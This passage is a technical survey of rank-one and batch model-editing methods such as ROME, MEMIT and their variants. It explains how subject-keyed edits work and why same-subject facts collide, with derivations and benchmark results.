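# Knowledge that resists subject-keyed rank-one editing in language models

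## How a rank-one edit uses the subject of a fact as its key

Rank-one model editing, or ROME, is a method for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it together with a theory of where such models store facts. An unedited GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". After ROME changes one of the model's weight matrices, the model completes it with "Paris". Ideally, the edit works for every wording of the question and does not affect what the model outputs about any other building. Editing a fact in GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

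ROME edits a fact through its subject. When the model reads "Space Needle", it produces a particular internal vector, and ROME changes the matrix so that this vector retrieves "Paris". This suits a fact about one named thing with one right answer. Much of what language models have learned doesn't fit that pattern. A person can have several siblings, a name can have variants, and the procedure for long division isn't about any particular thing. The problems with editing such knowledge follow largely from the details of the mechanism.

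### The matrix as a store of facts

Researchers in model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT models split "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le". The model keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer adds to that vector in two stages. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, which expands it, and applies a non-linear function to get a vector k. It then multiplies k by a second matrix, W, and adds the product Wk to the running vector. In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 entries and Wk has 1,600.

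ROME edits a weight matrix W, which it treats as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.) If the columns of a matrix K are all the keys and the columns of V are their values, training is assumed to have found a W for which WK ≈ V. The fit is only approximate because the matrix holds far more pairs than a key has dimensions. Because W is linear, similar keys return similar values, so no key can have an entry entirely separate from the others.

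The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, here the "le" in "Space Needle", because that is the first point at which the model has read the whole name. Attention in these models runs from left to right, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, so the vector at "Space" contains nothing about "Needle". For the same reason, if the relation follows the name, the vector at "le" contains nothing about the relation. Diffusion language models don't have this constraint because they read in both directions. In one of them, LLaDA-8B, edits written at the first token of the name, or at an average over the name, also succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

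Meng and colleagues also had experimental evidence for this choice. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt. The first run is normal, and the second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. The third adds the same noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise cut that probability from 27.0% to 8.5% on average. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 percentage points. Most of the effect at that token came through the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs there across several consecutive layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

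### Key, value, insertion

ROME starts by computing the key, k*. It feeds the model short random texts that end in the subject's name, reads off k at the last subject token in the chosen layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL), and averages the results, because the vector varies somewhat with the text before the name. The 2022 paper reports 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens each in its main text, but 20 in an appendix. Removing the prefixes lowered ROME's combined score on its main benchmark modestly, from 89.2 to 86.1. This step doesn't use the relation, so k* is the same vector whether the edit concerns the Space Needle's city, height or architect.

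Next comes the value, v*. ROME looks for a vector z that, put in place of the MLP's output at the last subject token, makes the model predict the new object. It finds z by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, on a loss with two terms:

loss(z) = average of −log P(new object | prefix + prompt) + D(z)

The first term rewards the new answer, averaged over the random prefixes. D(z) is a penalty for shifting the model's predictions for the prompt "{subject} is a". It measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower when the edit changes its city. No weights change during this search. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the key as encoding the entity, and the value as encoding the relation and the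 object together.

What remains is to write the pair into the matrix. ROME wants a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* exactly and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible, in the sense of least squares. The original W, as a least-squares solution, satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtract one equation from the other, write C for KKᵀ, and the result is

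Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The true K is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C, up to a scale factor that cancels out, from 100,000 key vectors that the model produced on Wikipedia text. They sampled all kinds of tokens, not just names.

### What the edit does to every other key

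Multiply the new matrix by some other key k′ and the side effects can be read off:

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + (v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The fraction at the end is a single number, the key overlap between k′ and k*. Every key in the model moves in the same direction, the direction of the edit, and the overlap fixes how far. At an overlap of 1 the other key receives the whole change, and at 0 it receives none. (Values below 0 or above 1 are possible too.)

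As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W maps each key to itself before the edit. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2). The edit must change the output for k* by v* − Wk* = (−1, 2).

| Key | Overlap with k* | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

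The key (0.8, 0.6) belongs to some other subject that nobody meant to edit, and its output has moved by 0.8 × (−1, 2).

C matters because text uses some directions more than others. Take k* = (1, 1) and k′ = (1, 0). If C is the identity, the overlap is 0.5. If text uses the first direction heavily, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, the overlap drops to 0.1, because the formula discounts what the two keys share with many others. An edit at one key may therefore have little effect on a key that looks similar, or a larger effect on one that looks different.

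Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same coefficient and measured it for pairs among 128 subjects in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most overlaps were close to zero, and more of them were in the larger models of a family, but the distribution had a heavy tail in every layer. In the first layer of four GPT models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky exceeded 0.95, and in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, it was 1.00. Editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes Bukovsky a French speaker. This pair is an extreme case because ROME normally edits a later layer, though other pairs overlap in later layers too.

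### MEMIT and the softer constraint

Applied to one fact after another, ROME wears the model out. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it did well for about ten successive edits to GPT-J and was deteriorating by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, writes a whole batch of facts at once. Put the keys of the new facts in the columns of K₁ and the outputs wanted for them in M₁. The change to the original matrix W₀ is then

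Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁

R is the gap between what the matrix returns now and what it should return. C₀ has the same role as C, but is multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones.

MEMIT drops the constraint that Ŵk* equal v*. It minimises the sum of squared errors over old and new pairs together, so the solution may miss the target for a new fact if that keeps the other errors smaller. For a single edit, the output for the edited key moves by a fraction a/(1 + a) of the intended change, where a = (C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. In the example above, with C₀ as the identity, a equals 1 and the output stops halfway, at (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 2). The changes in every other key's output shrink by the same factor, so relaxing the constraint does not make the edit more selective between two overlapping keys.

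MEMIT also spreads each change across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME, which made the edits one at a time. Much of this advantage has to do with editing in batches. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) compared the two methods on single edits to one layer, using a stabilised variant of ROME. The combined scores were nearly identical, at 89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 92.34 for both on GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, ROME scored slightly higher, 91.69 to 90.86, mostly because its exact constraint carried over better to reworded prompts.

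In the MEMIT paper, a batch may not contain two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. For example, the method as defined can change Michael Jordan's sport to baseball or to soccer, but not to both.

### The 2022 results and what they measured

For their main test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings (one is "Gazi University is headquartered in") and prompts about other organisations that are headquartered in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent.

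Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score, a measure of generalisation, applies the same test to the rewordings. The neighbourhood score, a measure of specificity, turns the comparison round: for the other organisations, Ankara should still beat Glasgow. On 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

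| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The 75.4 is only 2.7 points below the unedited model's score of 78.1. Fine-tuning could match ROME on the edited prompt, but it either changed answers about neighbouring subjects too or failed to carry over to new wordings.

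These scores are fairly easy to do well on, though, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, which is much weaker than the model reliably saying it. The new object's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on rewordings. The rewordings change the phrasing around "Gazi University" but never the name itself, and the neighbourhood prompts ask the same question about other subjects, never a different question about the same subject. An edit that made the model answer "Glasgow" to every question about Gazi University could therefore score very well on all three measures.

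The older benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service (1958), a rewording of it, and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, which is used to check for damage. After ROME's edits, the model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly. ROME's specificity score of 24.2% matched the unedited model's, but every method in the comparison scored between 23% and 25%. Meng and colleagues concluded that random unrelated questions detect damage poorly, because spillover mostly affects similar subjects.

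They also tested the choice of token directly by repeating the ROME edit at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits at the last subject token worked best, with both generalisation and specificity peaking in the middle layers and generalisation highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens had worse generalisation, specificity or both.

Making such an edit requires access to a model's weights, which people who can only send prompts to a commercial model don't have. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models of modest size. The largest in the two 2022 papers was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. Recent work still uses models of modest size. *KLOD* (2026) runs ROME and AlphaEdit, a later method that confines the update to directions the preserved keys do not use, on Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. Both methods take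 the key from the last subject token.

### Four assumptions

The procedure takes several things for granted that the benchmarks rarely put under strain.

The fact must have an identifiable subject, because someone has to mark the words in the prompt that name it before ROME can compute anything. This is easy for a fact about the Space Needle. A rule or a procedure may have no such words, in which case editing it requires finding another place to write the change.

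On average, the last token of the name identifies the subject, as the sweep over positions showed, but Meng and colleagues published exceptions from their own traces. The decisive computation took place at "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player, at "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric ("Electric" contributed little), and at "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died.

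A rank-one edit assumes that every mention of the subject produces nearly the same key, and that no other text does. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found problems with both assumptions in *Keys to Robust Edits*. They took 100 CounterFact subjects in Llama-2, had another model rephrase each name ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), and compared the keys using a measure closely related to key overlap. The rephrased names generally scored below 0.4, where 1.0 means an identical key. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt gave scores from 0.2 to 0.9. ROME's edits succeeded on 100.0% of the original prompts, 89.8% of prompts with the long unrelated text added, and 61.0% of prompts with the subject rephrased. Yan and colleagues then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys that were too close to the key of an unrelated subject. They found that a passage on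 career assists ending in the word "Kobe" produced a key close to the one for Michael Jordan.

A rank-one edit stores one value, v*, for each key, k*. The relation plays no part in computing k*, so every question that opens with the Space Needle's name produces a key whose overlap with k* is at or near 1, and retrieves the same edited value. That value has to make the model answer Paris when the question is about the city, without changing its answer when the question is about the height. The loss function protects only one prompt from such unwanted changes, "{subject} is a". A second edit that assigns a different value to the same key conflicts with the first.

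Meng and colleagues wrote in the ROME paper that they had not investigated "logical, spatial, or numerical knowledge". They also noted that their edits work in only one direction, so a model taught a new landmark for Seattle does not also learn that the landmark is in Seattle. The MEMIT paper's longer list of exclusions includes spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics, and "linguistic knowledge, procedural knowledge, or even symmetric relations". Later research has mostly kept to facts that can be written as subject-relation-object triples. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) attributes this to convenience, since a triple comes with a clear unit to edit, a target output and established metrics.

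### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If ROME can change a fact by editing layer 18, that does not necessarily mean the fact was stored there, nor does a failed edit necessarily mean the knowledge is stored elsewhere. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the link between location and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one to find the layers that carried it, and then edited each one at nine different layers. For many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

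The tracing results did not help predict which edits would work. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. A statistical model based only on the edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor result. But Hase and colleagues found the same thing with fine-tuning, MEMIT, the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Across those tasks, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation. They suggest that each layer adds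 to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still accept causal tracing's finding that the last subject token is on average the best position for ROME, but tracing does not inform the choice of layer.

Researchers have been slow to stop choosing layers by causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) still uses it to pick MEMIT's layers, and finds that recall is concentrated in a few layers in Qwen3, occurs in early layers in Llama-3.1 and is spread across many layers in OLMo2. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such edits, reports a case more in line with Hase and colleagues' findings. Tracing identified layer 7, but editing a later layer gave similar results to editing that one.

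*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the same point more strongly, using a different behaviour, truthfulness, and a different component, attention heads. Earlier work had localized truthfulness to 16 of the 1,024 heads in a seven-billion-parameter model. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at those heads, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model to be truthful. The best edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked as well too, and so did editing just one head, for five of the 24 they tried. They concluded that a successful edit is "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

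A failed edit is no better as evidence of where knowledge is stored. When ROME cannot install a new rule, or a fact under an unusual name, the key may have come from the wrong token, later mentions may have produced different keys, or there may be no single value that produces the intended answers. The knowledge could still be stored in the matrix that ROME edited. The failure shows only that writing this value under this key at this layer did not change the answer. Before drawing conclusions about storage, researchers would have to rule out the other explanations, at least by trying other tokens and layers and searching for the best edit at each.

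## Several facts about the same subject

ROME or MEMIT can easily edit a model to say that a man called John Smith plays basketball, or that he comes from England. Adding both facts is not easy because of the keys these methods use, even though a basketball player can come from England.

The prompts "John Smith plays" and "John Smith comes from" are identical through "Smith". The model has not yet read the relation at that point, so both edits have exactly the same key. The matrix would have to return two different values for that key, one that produces "basketball" and one that produces "England". *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) calls this a key collision.

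### Two values for one key

If ROME makes the edits one after the other, the first makes the matrix return v₁ for the key k. The second completely replaces v₁ with v₂, because ROME's constraint is exact. The model keeps the fact that John Smith plays basketball only if v₂ also encodes it. It may, because the search for v₂ runs on a model that already contains the first edit, but no term in the loss rewards this.

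MEMIT can write both facts in one batch, and then neither overwrites the other. It computes the two values separately on the unedited model, which gives two residuals, r₁ = v₁ − W₀k and r₂ = v₂ − W₀k. With the same key in both columns of K₁, the MEMIT formula simplifies, because RK₁ᵀ becomes (r₁ + r₂)kᵀ and K₁K₁ᵀ becomes 2kkᵀ. The output for k therefore changes by

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) × kᵀ(C₀ + 2kkᵀ)⁻¹k

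The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, turns this into

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) × a / (1 + 2a), where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

At a = 10 the factor is 10/21, so the output moves by about 95% of the average of r₁ and r₂, and this change approaches the exact average as a grows. When the same input has two different targets, least squares gives a result between them. The vector halfway between "basketball" and "England" may not produce either word.

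A two-dimensional example shows how much can be lost. Let W₀ and C₀ be the identity and k = (1, 0), and let the two edits have targets (0, 2) and (0, −2). The residuals are (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), which add up to (−2, 0). Here a = 1, so the output moves by a third of that sum, from (1, 0) to about (0.33, 0). The targets differ only in their second coordinate, where the residuals cancel.

When n facts share one key, the factor becomes a/(1 + na), so each fact contributes less than 1/n of its intended change. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, derived a general version for keys that are similar but not identical. Each edited key receives a weighted mixture of all the residuals in the batch, with weights that depend on how similar the keys are. In two subjects they examined, a fact's weight on its own residual fell steadily as they added more facts about the subject, while the weights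 on the subject's other facts rose. Facts about other subjects had negligible weight. A fact's own residual still had the largest weight, which would be impossible with identical keys, so the keys must have differed slightly.

### A hundred facts about John Smith

Dong and colleagues tested the collision with two datasets that differ only in their subjects. Both use the same 100 relations, each paired with one object. The relations apply to people and come from Wikidata, an open database. In one dataset, all 100 facts are about John Smith, as in "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama". In the other, each fact is about a different person. For example, Sciama is given as Paul Morand's advisor.

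When the edits had different subjects, MEMIT's success rate hardly changed as the batch grew to 100. When every edit was about John Smith, the rate dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. The table gives the share of successful edits at a batch size of 100. Dong and colleagues proposed MEMIT-Merge as a repair. Fine-tuning is an ordinary gradient update of one layer.

| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | Fine-tuning, 100 subjects | Fine-tuning, one subject |
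|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning is a control because it never assigns a value to a key. In three of the models, its success rate was slightly higher when the facts shared one subject, and in Llama-3-8B it was slightly lower, so a hundred facts about one person are not inherently too hard to learn. The Qwen results are weak evidence for this because fine-tuning succeeded only 23% of the time, which left little room for it to get worse. The GPT-J and Llama-3-8B results are better evidence, though fine-tuning did a lot of damage there, with specificity between 0.22 and 0.27, compared with at least 0.98 for MEMIT's edits to John Smith.

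Dong and colleagues also tested how the distance between keys affects editing, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average Euclidean distance between the keys in a batch was 0 for "John Smith's {relation} is", as expected from left-to-right reading, and about 26 for different people. Rewording the John Smith facts as "The name of the {relation} of John Smith is" gave an intermediate distance of 10.5. In this wording the relation comes before the name, so the vector at "Smith" can contain some information about the relation. Fewer edits succeeded when the keys were closer together. Collisions therefore depend partly on phrasing, and an editor could reduce them by putting the relation first, but this would help only to the extent that users phrase their questions the same way.

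### One value for all the facts

An unedited model already keeps many facts under one key. The vector it computes at the end of a famous footballer's name has to help answer questions about the player's club, country and language. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* summarises the usual account for left-to-right models, in which the subject's position accumulates attributes regardless of the question, and the model selects the relevant one later, at the end of the prompt. If this account is right, one value can carry several facts, as long as the search for that value takes all of them into account.

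MEMIT-Merge does this. It groups the facts in a batch by subject and looks for one vector v that minimises the summed loss over the group:

v = the vector that minimises Σⱼ −log P(oⱼ | John Smith, rⱼ)

Here oⱼ is the new object for relation rⱼ (a relation, not a residual), and the model computes each probability with v in place of the MLP's output at "Smith". The columns for John Smith now all have the same residual r, so their updates no longer conflict. With two columns, the output moves by 2r × a/(1 + 2a), which is 95% of the way to the intended value when a = 10.

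Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that MEMIT-Merge has a success rate "exceeding 90%", but that figure is for the batch size at which MEMIT has dropped to around 50%, which is fewer than ten facts. At a batch size of 100, MEMIT-Merge's success rate was between 0.51 and 0.71, roughly double MEMIT's. One vector may be unable to carry a hundred arbitrary facts, or the search may fail to find a vector that could. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

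Specificity on the John Smith batches was 0.98 or higher for both MEMIT and MEMIT-Merge, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 when the subjects differed. Dong and colleagues attribute MEMIT's high score to its failed edits, which would have left the model largely unchanged, but MEMIT-Merge scored just as high with about twice as many successful edits. A simpler explanation is that a batch about one person writes to a single key, while a batch about 100 people writes to 100 keys, each of which can affect others.

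EAMET, the method from Dai and colleagues, is a less drastic repair. It computes the residuals one at a time and penalises each new one if its similarities to the earlier residuals don't match the similarities between the corresponding keys. Facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, so their residuals end up similar but not necessarily identical. Dai and colleagues tested EAMET on 10,000 simultaneous zsRE edits, some of which share subjects. As the number of facts per subject rose, the other editors' success rates clearly fell, while EAMET's stayed stable. Over the whole batch in Qwen2.5-7B, EAMET succeeded on 91.0% of edits and MEMIT on 54.1%. On CounterFact, where all the subjects in the batch were different, both succeeded on about 90%.

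Llama-2-7B showed the reverse pattern, with MEMIT doing far worse on CounterFact (25.0%) than on zsRE (76.6%), so shared subjects can't be the only thing that makes large batches fail. The breakdown by number of facts per subject is better evidence of key collisions than the totals.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

Merging requires all of a subject's new facts to be available at once, but in practice they may arrive at different times. John Smith may change jobs in March and move house in June. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of edits as well as batches. They first had to build a benchmark, because CounterFact has only 1.1 facts per subject (21,919 records for 20,391 subjects). Their benchmark, S2RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing), has 22,064 records for 4,503 subjects, with between 3 and 13 per subject. For example,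 one group of edits to the 2012 film *Double Xposure* moves it from China to Głogów County in Poland, changes its date to 1910 and adds 15 minutes to its length.

In a pilot study on GPT-J with CounterFact facts, Duan and colleagues edited one, two or three facts per subject while keeping the total number of MEMIT edits fixed. Efficacy and the paraphrase score fell as the number of facts per subject rose. Answers about neighbouring subjects and the model's general ability to predict text were unaffected.

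They then compared six editing methods on S2RKE in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times with different facts. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT that also uses the attention output when computing values) all did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods that don't use subject keys were hardly affected. But these methods were weaker to begin with, so they may again seem robust partly because their scores had less room to fall.

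Duan and colleagues also tested whether a later edit to the same subject damages an earlier one. They made a series of edits and scored the first one at the end. In one condition, the last edit had the same subject as the first, and in the other it had a different subject. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. Both conditions involved a series of edits, so general damage from repeated editing can't explain the difference. Duan and colleagues call the effect "related knowledge perturbation" but did not propose a repair. In GPT-J, they also confirmed that two facts about one subject have keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and that the first of two such edits succeeded less often than it did when the subjects differed.

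Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, used S2RKE to test how well merged values work when users ask about the edited facts in a different form. An edit might use the statement "John Smith comes from England", while a user asks a question or gives an instruction. They added random noise to the values and recorded how much they could add before the model's answers to the original statements became unreliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the limit was noise with an average length of 92.9 for a single fact's value and 23.3 for a merged value. Changing the form of the prompt moved the output of the edited matrix by about 26.1, slightly more than the limit for a merged value.

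They trace the low tolerance to the search for the merged value. Two facts about one subject pull the value in nearly perpendicular directions, so only a small region satisfies all the facts. The comparison of 26.1 with 23.3 is only suggestive, however, because the tolerance was measured with noise in random directions, while a change of wording moves the output in a particular direction.

Their own method, RoSE, searches for the merged value using several phrasings of each fact. It also replaces the matrix C with the identity, because C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between keys in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. On instruction-style questions about S2RKE facts, in per cent:

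| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 35.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 87.3 |

AlphaEdit did no better than MEMIT in Llama. It protects keys the edit isn't meant to affect, which is little help when the conflicting facts share a single key.

Liu and colleagues argue that C is redundant because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular anyway, and removing it lowered their locality score by only about half a point. Their argument is hard to reconcile with pairs of subjects whose keys overlap heavily, such as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. In a test of single-fact edits in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, however, removing C lowered success on rewordings from 65.3% to 59.6%, and the share of unrelated prompts with an unchanged top answer from 88.0% to 83.4%. Whether C can be removed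 may depend on the model and on how many facts share a key. RoSE also keeps the main restriction of MEMIT-Merge, which is that all of a subject's facts have to change together.

### One edit that changes other answers

A single edit can cause a collision, because it replaces the value that the model's other facts about the subject rely on. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 XL. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, the model's answer for his club changed from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

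The standard CounterFact scores miss this damage, so Liu and colleagues added other questions about the edited subject, using relations that don't occur in CounterFact. Their score is the share of these questions on which the unedited model's answer remains more probable than the edit's new object, so it is 100% before editing. After a ROME edit, it was 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2 XL, the new object was therefore more probable than the original answer on most questions unrelated to the edit. MEMIT scored 61.3% on a smaller sample of single edits to GPT-2 XL.

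Even these figures may understate the problem. In the Messi example, the score measures only whether "FC Barcelona" is still more probable than "Chinese", so the model could answer "Shanghai Shenhua" and pass.

Their remedy is to take the key from a position where the model has read both the subject and the relation. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's, and found that restoring vectors had almost no effect except at the last relation token. In GPT-2 XL the average effect there was 2.23%, compared with at most 0.06% elsewhere. The last relation token is usually also the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, which weakens this evidence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a similar late effect at the answer position in four models and treats it as expected for that reason. For editing,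 the performance of the edits matters more than the tracing results.

The method, RETS, performs a ROME-style edit at the last relation token in a later layer (36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL). This creates the opposite problem. Keys at that position contain a lot about the relation and not much about the subject, so changing Messi's native language may change everyone else's. RETS therefore adds a constraint: the edited matrix should also keep its outputs for 20,000 other prompts with different subjects. In the formula, the keys of those prompts simply join C. Results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent except for fluency, which scores the quality of generated text:

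| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 626.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 623.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 622.6 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 577.4 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 | 626.1 |

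RETS nearly doubles the score for other relations but loses about 25 points on rewordings and 7 on other subjects. The constraint also makes the generated text less fluent, and removing it restores normal fluency. The pattern is the same on GPT-J, where RETS averages slightly lower than ROME across the four percentage scores (80.7 against 81.7). The 20,000 prompts come from CounterFact, which is also the test dataset, so the score for other subjects may be somewhat inflated.

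Key similarity explains why the trade-off is so hard to avoid. At the last relation token, keys had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 for prompts about other subjects with the same relation, but 0.39 for rewordings of a prompt. An edit at this position therefore tends to carry over to other people more readily than to rewordings of the prompt about the intended person.

Moving the key to the relation should in principle help with John Smith's two facts as well, since "plays" and "comes from" would supply different keys. But Liu and colleagues developed RETS for one edit at a time and left batches and sequences of edits to later work. In a batch, collisions could well reappear between edits that change different people's sports.

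### When the model reads in both directions

If key collisions come from left-to-right reading, they should be weaker in diffusion language models, where the vector at "Smith" can contain information about a relation that follows it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* shows that this happens in LLaDA-8B. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation in the first layer preserved 84% of that layer's causal effect on the answer, compared with 21% when they could attend only to each other.

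The same study used this model to test the convention of editing at the last subject token. In LLaDA every token of the name has access to all of it, as well as to the relation, so any of them might do. The researchers chose a position on one set of 4,694 edits and then checked the choice on 1,000 others. On those 1,000, in per cent:

| Position of the edit | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Reverse questions |
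|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 97.5 | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| Average over the name | 97.9 | 75.4 | 58.6 |
| Last subject token | 98.2 | 82.1 | 61.0 |

Reverse questions give the object and ask for the subject. Edits work at all three positions, which supports the idea that the last token is indispensable in GPT models because of their left-to-right attention. That idea doesn't explain why the last token is still the best choice for rewordings, by 14.5 points over the first. The researchers suggest that later positions gather more of the surrounding context even when all positions have access to it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar result for MEMIT edits in LLaDA and in Dream, another diffusion model. The edits worked best at the last subject token, stayed strong at the first and were much less effective after the name. Dream started from the weights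 of a left-to-right model and could have inherited the preference, but LLaDA was trained from scratch.

A key that depends on the relation also makes an edit harder to reach from a new wording. In LLaDA, rewording a question about an edited fact reduced the key overlap to about 0.6, while in a left-to-right model it stays at or near 1 as long as the name comes first. For the same reason, an edit to John Smith's sport should have less effect on a question about his country. Running the batch of 100 John Smith facts on a diffusion model and comparing it with the batch of 100 different people would test this directly.

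## Questions with more than one right answer

The Roman Empire lay in both Europe and Asia, so a question about its continent has more than one right answer. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its example of a fact that current editing methods handle badly, with Africa as the new answer. The example ignores the fact that the real empire also held North Africa. Many other relations are one-to-many, since a person can have several siblings or occupations and a film can have several actors.

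An editor who writes the new fact as a triple gets (Roman Empire, continent, Africa), which could stand for any of three requests:

| Request | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Europe with Africa | Europe, Asia | Africa, Asia |
| Add Africa | Europe, Asia | Europe, Asia, Africa |
| Replace the whole set | Europe, Asia | Africa |

ROME's loss contains only the new object, so ROME treats all three requests alike, even when a request names Europe as the object to remove.

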